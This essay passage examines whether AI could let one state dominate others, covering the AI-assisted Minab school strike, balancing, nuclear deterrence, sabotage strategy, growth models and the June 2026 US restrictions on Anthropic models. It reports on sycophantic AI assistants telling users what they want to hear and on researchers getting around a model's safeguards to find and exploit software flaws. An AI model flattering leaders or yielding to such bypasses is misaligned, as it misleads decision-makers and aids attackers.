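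The thesis fitted the Soviet Union, which collapsed four years later under a huge military burden. But the United States pulled further ahead, even as its defence spending fell from about 6 per cent of GDP in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent by 2000. In 2002 Kennedy marvelled at how cheaply it had become the only superpower. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the 2008 financial crisis then revived his thesis. In 2024 the US government spent more on interest than on defence, but tax cuts, pensions and health care had added more to its debt than wars had.

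Kennedy identified a real danger, but we can't tell from his theory how much commitment is too much. Overstretch is also a poor safeguard for other countries because it can take decades to weaken a dominant state, whereas the United States captured Baghdad only three weeks after invading Iraq in 2003.

### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tested whether power changes how individuals think. In the best-known experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked some students to recall a time when they had power over someone, and others to recall a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of those who had recalled having power, 33 per cent drew the letter so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of the others. The psychologists concluded that power makes people less likely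 to take another person's point of view.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the experiment with more than 3,000 people at 20 sites and online, and found practically no effect.

Research on advice is more relevant to governments. Kelly See and colleagues (2011) found that people with more power were more confident and took less advice, both in experiments and in a survey where colleagues rated how well these people listened. The survey could not show that power was the cause, since confident people who ignore advice may win more promotions. The experiments were also far smaller than the failed replication.

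Laboratory studies give little support to the idea that power quickly changes how a person thinks. These studies are less relevant to presidents, who hold real power for years and appoint their own advisers. Subordinates have reason to flatter a president even if power doesn't change the president's psychology.

### The 2026 war on Iran

Whatever lesson Americans drew from the Iraq War did not last. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Responsible Statecraft called it Trump's second regime-change war in less than two months.

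That morning an American strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 120 of the dead were children. KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

American planners were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture, then proposes which unit should strike a target and how. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes.

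Accounts of what caused the Minab school strike differ mainly in emphasis. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was more likely the cause than new technology. By July, CNN's sources said the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The software for developing targets already contained alerts about the old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The retired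 general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision.

Most of these claims could be true together. The error seems to have begun with records that still listed the site as military. Software that cuts planning from days to minutes may have left less time to find the error, though it did not create it. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. That gap explains little about Minab if the main fault lay in the records.

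The government's conduct afterwards fits Fulbright's warning better than the strike itself does. Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that four months later the administration had neither accepted blame nor published its findings. According to DeCamp (2026), Pentagon officials planned in October to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Elections are supposed to help a democracy correct its mistakes, which they cannot do if the government hides those mistakes from voters.

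The military tightened its targeting procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

### Whether better machine advice would help

AI could probably prevent some errors like the one at Minab. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check would be cheap, and it would not be affected by fatigue or career worries. But commanders could still ignore it, as they apparently ignored the existing alerts.

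Human advisers do have careers to lose. In June 2025 a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites. The administration later fired the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, according to Egypt Independent. It did not say that the assessment was the reason, but other analysts could infer that contradicting the president might put their own jobs at risk.

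An AI adviser would escape that pressure only if its makers did. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, partly because the people who rated answers during training sometimes preferred agreement to accuracy. Developers can train their models not to do this, but a government can choose which developer to use. Segal notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using its model Claude in Iran. The dispute showed other suppliers that resisting the government could be expensive, although it was not about unwelcome advice.

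Suppose a president thinks it 70 per cent likely that another country is hiding weapons, and consults a system that is right four times out of five. If the system reports no weapons, the president should lower the estimate to about 37 per cent. Now suppose the system has learned to agree with whoever is asking. Its answer contains no information about the weapons, but a president who trusts it as before will raise the estimate to about 90 per cent. Bad machine advice can therefore be worse than none, especially if several agencies consult the same model and count its answers as independent confirmation.

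Honest, accurate advice would correct mistaken beliefs, but it would not make the leader suffer more for mistakes or make the leader's aims more modest. It could even make some wars more likely. Presidents who doubt that a war would be short and easy have a selfish reason to avoid it, and they would lose that reason if a reliable system correctly predicted that it would be both.

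## Whether AI removes the limits on a dominant state

A government that expects an easy victory may still hold back if other countries can punish it later. Dominant states have had reason to worry about this because weaker states could balance against them and because, as Gilpin stressed, their own technology spread to competitors. After 1949, dominant states could not attack a nuclear-armed rival without risking their own cities. They also needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders, and workers and trading partners to provide the money.

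If AI removed these limits, other countries would have much less protection against a leading state that turned selfish. Advocates of American leadership could reply that this makes it more urgent to stay ahead of China, since a dominant China would also be free of the same limits.

### Why few states balanced after 1991

Balancing was a weak limit on the United States even before AI. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance would be durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was too little American involvement in the world.

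Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, explained why other states had not allied against the United States. It was about to spend more on defence in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined, which would take only 3.5 per cent of its GDP. Oceans protected it and made it less frightening to others. China, Russia, Japan and Germany live close to other strong states, so any of them that armed heavily enough to challenge the United States would alarm its neighbours first. They would also have to hold an alliance together while a single government in Washington worked against it. Coalitions had stopped Napoleon and others from becoming dominant, but Brooks and Wohlforth knew of none that had brought down an already dominant state.

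They also distinguished talk from action. Russia and China announced a "strategic partnership", but most major powers had been cutting military spending as a share of GDP since 1995.

The largest change since then has come from China, which now has more warships than the United States. That took about two decades and resulted from one country's growth rather than from a coalition. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) thinks other countries' reactions to Trump's threats should surprise nobody. Perhaps the theory is right but states balance slowly, which would matter a great deal if AI sped up everything else.

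### The dispute over soft balancing

Some scholars thought that states had been quietly balancing all along. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, argued that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had mostly given up on rival alliances and arms races but were not helpless. He defined soft balancing as tacit cooperation short of a formal alliance, such as a limited security agreement, joint exercises or collaboration in an international body. It could turn into open balancing if the strong state became more threatening. The best-known example is French, German and Russian opposition to the invasion of Iraq.

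Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, replied that states obstruct one another for many ordinary reasons, and that an action counts as balancing only if the state would not have taken it against a less powerful United States. They proposed four other explanations: economic interest, worries about regional security, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics. They found no evidence of soft balancing in the opposition to the Iraq war, Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, or European military cooperation. France had obstructed the United States even in the 1960s, when the United States still had a rival of equal military strength, by leaving NATO's military command and buying large amounts of American gold.

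Their test is hard to meet because people can act from more than one motive. A French official in 2003 could have thought the invasion foolish and also worried about a country that could invade without anyone's permission. But they were right that the opposition did little harm to the United States and did not prevent the war.

Soft balancing may work better over a longer period. Friedman and Long's *Soft Balancing in the Americas* describes how countries facing American military intervention opposed it through international law, diplomacy and public criticism, without forming military alliances. In 1936 the United States accepted a treaty rule against intervening in its neighbours' affairs, although no combination of Latin American armies could have defeated it. But in 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government. This kind of pressure restrains a state only while that state cares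 what others think of it.

### Balancing against a leader in AI

Amodei's comparison to a war between humans and mice implies that if only one state controlled powerful AI, balancing against it would be useless. He accepts that defences against drones, cyberattacks and propaganda could exist, but thinks they would work only if the defender had comparably powerful AI.

Weaker states have traditionally compensated by combining their forces. If two countries each have 500 tanks, together they have 1,000. Ten countries with last year's AI model have more copies of it, but that doesn't give them this year's model. They could pool their chips to train a better one, but American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Pooling would therefore help most if China joined, and many of the countries that fear American dominance also fear China.

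By some of Brooks and Wohlforth's own reasoning, other states might still oppose a leader in AI. They tolerated American power partly because it was far away and the United States was not trying to seize their territory. Distance does not slow down a cyberattack, so a leader in AI might frighten more countries than the United States did in 2002. And if coalitions can stop a state from becoming dominant but cannot topple one that already is, rivals have a strong reason to act before the leader becomes dominant.

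The answer also depends on how much technology contributes to a state's power. Brooks and Wohlforth later argued that China was much further behind the leading state in technology than earlier rising powers had been. A reply published by the Cato Institute objected that a country doesn't have to lead in technology to be a leading power. India, for example, has a large economy, favourable geography and nuclear weapons. On that view, a country could be well behind in AI and still be very hard to dominate. The reply is convincing about past technological gaps, but it may not hold for a gap like the one Amodei imagines, especially on nuclear weapons.

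### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A country with nuclear weapons can answer an invasion by destroying the invader's cities, even if it would lose every battle. Amodei is not sure this threat would still deter a state with powerful AI. Such a state might find and strike submarines that carry nuclear missiles, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, so there would never be a clear moment to retaliate. Even if the weapons still worked, an attacker might bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. Amodei acknowledges that these things may not be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence.

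There is a good case that deterrence would survive, because a first strike has to be almost perfect and nobody can rehearse it. One surviving submarine could carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. To be 95 per cent confident of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.95 per cent for each.

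AI alone would not let an attacker find submarines, because seawater blocks radar and most radio signals. The attacker would also have to build and place large numbers of sensors, which would take time and which the other side might notice. Defenders can also respond cheaply by adding launchers and decoys, or by taking command systems off computer networks. British missile submarines carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which hackers cannot alter, with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed.

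The weak point in this argument is its assumption that each weapon would survive or fail independently of the others. An AI system that found one flaw in a country's command network might disable most of its weapons at once. Amodei therefore wants nuclear-armed democracies to make their forces more secure, but he warns that nobody can know in advance which defences would work.

A lead of several months seems very unlikely to give any leading state enough confidence to attack a large nuclear power. The century of military progress in a decade that Aschenbrenner describes might, though even then the state would be risking its own cities by relying on equipment it had never used. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Brazil and Indonesia are not among them. Even for a country that has them, threatening to use them would be no help against tariffs or the loss of access to an American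 model.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A nuclear power that expected its deterrent to fail eventually might try to stop the leading state before that happened. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

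*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would try to stop a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect to lose either to the rival or to an AI system that nobody controlled. The state could begin by spying on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and finally attack power plants or data centres. Since each side would know that the other could do this, neither would gain by bidding for sole control. The paper argues that the great powers are already roughly in this position. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

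This would restore balancing in a new form, since a state would not need to match the leader's AI to damage its data centres. But it is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, whereas one considering sabotage has to judge from outside whether a rival is about to succeed, and an important advance might be a better training method that no satellite can see.

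Suppose that a rival would lose 100 units of welfare if the leader came to dominate it, and that sabotage would certainly work but would lead to a war in which the rival lost 30. Sabotage is worthwhile if the rival thinks the leader's bid has more than a 30 per cent chance of success. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. A rival that underestimates the leader's progress will wait too long, while overestimating it may lead the rival to start a war to prevent domination that was not going to happen.

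The leader can also try to make sabotage pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War, but it proposes making AI infrastructure more resilient so that conflict is less tempting and American progress continues. That should make an attack on American data centres less likely. If it worked well enough, however, it would also remove one of the last ways for rivals to stop the United States from becoming dominant, giving them a reason to strike before the work was finished.

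### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A state might become dominant without attacking or threatening anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the leader in AI could do so through economic growth alone. He sets aside military responses and stresses that his conclusions are tentative.

For most of recent history, rich economies have grown at fairly steady rates, so one that began twice as large as another with the same growth rate stayed twice as large. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all human work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, and its growth would keep accelerating. Most economists do not expect this. He models it with the equation

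Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. The equation implies that a country's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they develop as follows.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
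|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| **25** | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| **40** | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| **49** | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2% |

Nothing dramatic seems to happen for the first 40 years, but the follower becomes almost irrelevant over the next nine. In year 50 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so it no longer describes anything real. Physical limits would slow growth before then, but the leader could still pull far ahead if output came to double every couple of years.

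Davidson raises several objections to his own model. One is that countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading and everyone else kept trading together, its output and theirs would start in a ratio of 1 to 3. With the same value of k, the American share would fall from 25 per cent to under 5 per cent in 30 years.

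A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable change would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. American companies, for instance, depend on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and would have to rediscover how to build them if trade stopped. Davidson doesn't think this dependence would protect other countries from a dominant one. If a sudden break in trade cut output everywhere to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also cut its trade ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get better terms. By the time its economy was doubling every year,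 a short slowdown would seem minor.

He is also not very worried that members of a winning bloc would turn on one another, though he sees why they might. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, but that is little comfort to a small member such as Denmark after American threats against its territory.

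Davidson takes copying much more seriously. Other countries can imitate technology that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling their best products abroad, and lose the income. Much of the world's industrial capacity is also outside the United States. American AI systems would be most valuable if they showed workers in Germany, for example, how to build robots in the factories there, but this would leave the robots in Germany.

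He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their export controls against autocracies, or if a small group seizes power in the leading country. A country that got far enough ahead could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

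In Davidson's model, a leader that shares its AI technology helps everyone but probably loses its dominance. To become overwhelmingly dominant, it has to withhold much of that benefit from other countries. This is awkward for anyone who defends a large lead in AI because other countries would benefit from it.

### When early leads last

In Davidson's model, the leader's advantage comes from its output. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, starts instead from a temporary lead in AI and asks when it would become self-reinforcing. Sytsma models two blocs that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

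The core of the model, without the hardware and the leader's initial head start, is a pair of equations. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, then

change in x = λₓx + βz

change in z = ρx + λ_z z.

A negative λ means that a gap shrinks by itself, mostly because the follower copies the leader. A positive λₓ means that better AI helps its owner improve AI faster, so the gap widens by itself. The parameter β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use.

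Leads can last even if copying is fairly quick. Suppose copying shrinks each gap by 20 per cent a year, and β and ρ are both 0.3. If the two gaps start equal, each also gains 30 per cent a year from the other, so both grow by about 10 per cent. If β and ρ were only 0.1, both would shrink. Scarce hardware weakens this loop because the leader cannot use more AI than its chips allow, but the leader may use its extra income to buy more chips than the follower can afford.

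Sytsma simulated 4,000 races with different values for these and other quantities. The leader's economy became at least 100 times as large as the follower's within 20 years in about half of the races, and the gap closed in roughly a fifth. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the initial lead from three to 24 months raised the share of races with a 100-fold gap from 46 to 62 per cent but hardly changed how often the gap closed.

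These shares are not probabilities, as Sytsma makes clear, and they depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the races were set up with a lead in AI that reinforces itself. Roughly 78 per cent of those races ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The simulations therefore show clearly that the outcome depends most on whether AI speeds up its own development faster than rivals can copy it, but they do not show whether this happens in reality.

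The results also support acting early. Once the leader was five times as rich as the follower, Sytsma let the follower's side take strong measures to slow the leader's research, use of AI and hardware. These measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of races without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. The model has no alliances, wars or explicit trade in goods, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under control. Omitting trade is serious because trade is the reason Davidson's leader needed half of the world economy.

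### How much fast copying proves

So far, rivals have copied AI models quickly. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, the following January. Davidson thinks OpenAI's announcement alone made the method easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on an answer. Other Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the best American models.

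This is strong evidence against a lasting monopoly on models under present conditions, in which American companies compete for foreign customers, publish some of their research and let almost anyone query their models. A government that kept the best models for its own use would cut off several of the ways knowledge now spreads, but spies and departing employees could still pass on what they know.

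The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. If AI capability doubled every eight months by some measure, a follower eight months behind would have half the leader's capability. If it doubled every two months, the same follower would have a sixteenth, even though it still copied the leader within eight months.

A companion article to the RAND study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, points out that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both eroded, and that DeepSeek seemed to repeat the pattern. But it distinguishes catching up in models from catching up in economic results. A country needs chips and electricity to put a model to work, and China is much further behind in chips than in models. The spread of technology will probably keep limiting the leader while models improve at about their present rate and companies are free to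 sell them. That limit would be much weaker if AI began to improve itself rapidly inside a closed government project.

### Soldiers, officials and workers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces did not fire. In August 1991 members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

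Amodei thinks AI could remove this limit. He imagines an army of millions of armed drones that could defeat other countries and follow every citizen at home. AI could also read most of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. His main fear for democracies is that one person or a small group could operate such an army without anyone else's cooperation.

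The more people it takes to carry out an illegal order, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. If each officer has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 65 per cent when the order requires ten officers and 19 per cent when it requires two.

Dominance abroad has depended on cooperation too. Britain ruled India largely through Indian soldiers and officials, and a mutiny by thousands of Indian sailors in 1946 was one sign that Britain could no longer count on them. A hegemon that does not rule other countries needs less foreign cooperation, but it still has to persuade its own citizens to risk their lives. American voters turned against the wars in Vietnam and Iraq as soldiers died. A government that could fight without soldiers would no longer have that reason to be cautious.

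Losing this restraint would not always be bad for other countries. The deaths of 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993 made the United States reluctant to intervene in Rwanda six months later. With automated forces, it might have saved many people there at little risk to Americans, as NATO did in Kosovo. Whether low-risk intervention is good depends on who decides when to use it, so there is reason to worry if only a few people decide.

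Economic dependence would probably last longer than dependence on soldiers. Davidson's German factories are valuable to American companies because robots cannot yet replace the people who work in them. Automated armies would also still need technicians, power stations and parts from abroad. If robots eventually did this work too, foreign workers would be in the same position as Lowenstein's horses.

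### Which limits would weaken first

The need for human cooperation is likely to weaken first because weakening it requires the least from AI. Systems only have to be reliable enough to do the work of staff officers, censors and some soldiers. American forces have already used software of this kind to plan strikes on Iran. A government also doesn't need to be ahead of its rivals to replace its own officials, so this limit could weaken in China, Russia and the United States at about the same time.

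Balancing by weaker states would probably fail next. It was slow and unreliable before AI, and it would become nearly useless if the leader were so far ahead that pooling their older models made no difference. China could still balance the United States on its own as long as it stayed within months of it in AI.

The spread of technology could outlast both as a limit if progress remains gradual. If AI rapidly improves itself and the government is determined to keep its models secret, this limit could fail within a year or two, well before robots replace factory workers. Nuclear deterrence would most likely be the last limit to fail, since an attacker would have to defeat several kinds of weapons at once and be almost certain of success.

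If the limits weaken in this order, the leading state could for a long time remain careful with nuclear-armed rivals while having less to fear from its own soldiers and voters. Its own citizens would be most exposed, along with people in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a dependable nuclear ally.

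## Whether the leading state shares AI with others

A country with neither nuclear weapons nor an AI industry could still do well under a dominant AI power that shared its technology. In Davidson's model, however, the leader has a reason not to share, because it would probably lose its dominance. The United States both shared and withheld AI in June 2026. Anthropic gave partners in more than 15 countries access to its most capable model, and ten days later the US government barred foreigners anywhere in the world from using the model's successor.

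### What a supplier can take back

A hosted model is an excludable good, meaning its provider can deny people access. Access can also run short, because every answer uses computing power that could have served another customer. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic brought back one of its models in July, subscribers on its main paid plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week.

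Published weights come much closer to a public good, since nobody can take them back. But running the largest open models takes several expensive AI chips, and the US government restricts who may buy the best chips. The developer can also withhold its next model.

Withholding a model can also protect people. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. If defenders get it first, everyone who uses the software is safer, including people without access to the model. Anthropic reasoned this way in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing.

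### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began as an American project. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, recalls hearing foreign diplomats complain about this in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organisations, many in power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times named 14 of the countries involved, which are listed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. They include Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but none of the 14 is in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic also offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation.

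On 9 June Anthropic released two new models built on the same underlying system. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The EU lost the access it had just won. Britain spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

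Five days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, Emmanuel Macron led talks on giving "trusted partners" access, as Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports. By then, the EU was dealing with the White House as well as Anthropic. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) points out that to regain access, Europe had to go through the government that could cut it off.

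On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed organisations on an approved list, and their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the ban on Fable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Every organisation on the list was American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

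OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day, but made it available only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this limit as a government request, although some accounts say that Washington barred a public release. The company accepted the request but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The request would have been hard to refuse, because the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier.

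The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. A week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released it on 9 July.

Foreign cyber defenders waited longer. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September and still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. How much of this was Anthropic's choice is hard to tell. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the administration had not published its new framework for frontier models, so outsiders didn't know whether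 it stops companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

### Treating a login as an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

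The department regularly sends chip companies private letters like this about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered all foreigners, wherever they were.

The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department the authority it now seemed to assume it had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

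Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The framework that asks companies to show the government their models before release is officially voluntary, but Kessler was describing what could happen to a company that declined.

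### Foreigners only, or everyone?

The United States government's order applied only to foreign nationals, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The company therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Accounts that say the United States cut off foreigners and accounts that say everyone lost access are both right.

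A few organisations kept an older model, Mythos Preview. The order did not name it, and Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. ENISA, which had been invited to join Glasswing, learned that access was no longer possible, Techzine reports.

The general shutdown may have helped foreigners get access back, because American companies lost the models too and had their own reasons to complain. According to DW, more than 170 technology executives signed an open letter warning that the ban took the strongest tools away from cyber defenders while China's capabilities advanced. Fewer of them might have signed if Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners.

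Companies are likely to get better at separating foreign users from American ones. During the ban, JPMorgan Chase cut off its staff in Hong Kong, and Lutnick's list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. A future order could therefore apply only to foreigners, who have no vote and less influence in Washington.

### The security case

Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws, and in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports a further suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained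 access to Mythos.

Anthropic repeated the Amazon test with weaker models. Several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If these results are correct, the bypass gave China nothing it didn't already have. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and its tests don't show whether a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the government had assessed the risk itself, but he disclosed little of that assessment.

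A worldwide ban has some justification, because an intruder can pose as a customer from any country and a government that fears a leak may not have time to sort friends from enemies. But the ban covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. It also continued for all foreign organisations even after Lutnick had had time to draw up a list of trusted American ones.

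The government also had its own reasons to keep Mythos scarce. Chatham House notes that Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use it in cyber operations against adversaries. A foreign government that used the same model to repair its networks would be better protected against all attackers, including the United States.

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic over their dispute about military uses of AI. The limits on GPT-5.6 make this less likely to be the full explanation, since OpenAI had no such dispute with the administration.

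### What others get, and who pays for it

The United States also promotes its AI abroad. The administration has its programme of export packages, and at a summit in India in February its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, offered to help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. Twenty-four governments have joined the Pax Silica declaration, which commits them to cooperate on secure AI supply chains. Kerry thinks the June order "set fire" to this strategy, because countries that buy American technology want to know it will keep working.

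| | Who pays | Who can cut users off | What users would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted American model** | The customer | The company or the US government | Only work already done |
| **American export package** | Mainly the foreign buyer | American suppliers or the US government | Chips already delivered |
| **Pax Silica** | Probably each member, for its own industry | Other members | Its own factories |
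| **Glasswing's repairs** | Anthropic, its partners and software maintainers | Nobody, once a repair is public | The repaired software |
| **Chinese open-weight model** | The developer for training, the user for hardware | Nobody, for models already released | The model |

The export programme is trade, which can benefit both sides but is not a gift. It also makes a country that runs American models on American chips more dependent, because Washington can withhold both the models and the chips. Membership of Pax Silica did not protect people in the other member countries from the June order, which applied to all foreigners.

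Glasswing has the best claim to have supplied a public good. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, many in software used around the world. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, a hospital in Peru can install it as easily as one in Ohio. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

The benefits were still uneven. Partners mostly scanned their own code, so a payment system used only in Peru would probably go unchecked unless someone there joined the scheme. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them, and much of that work falls to open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers.

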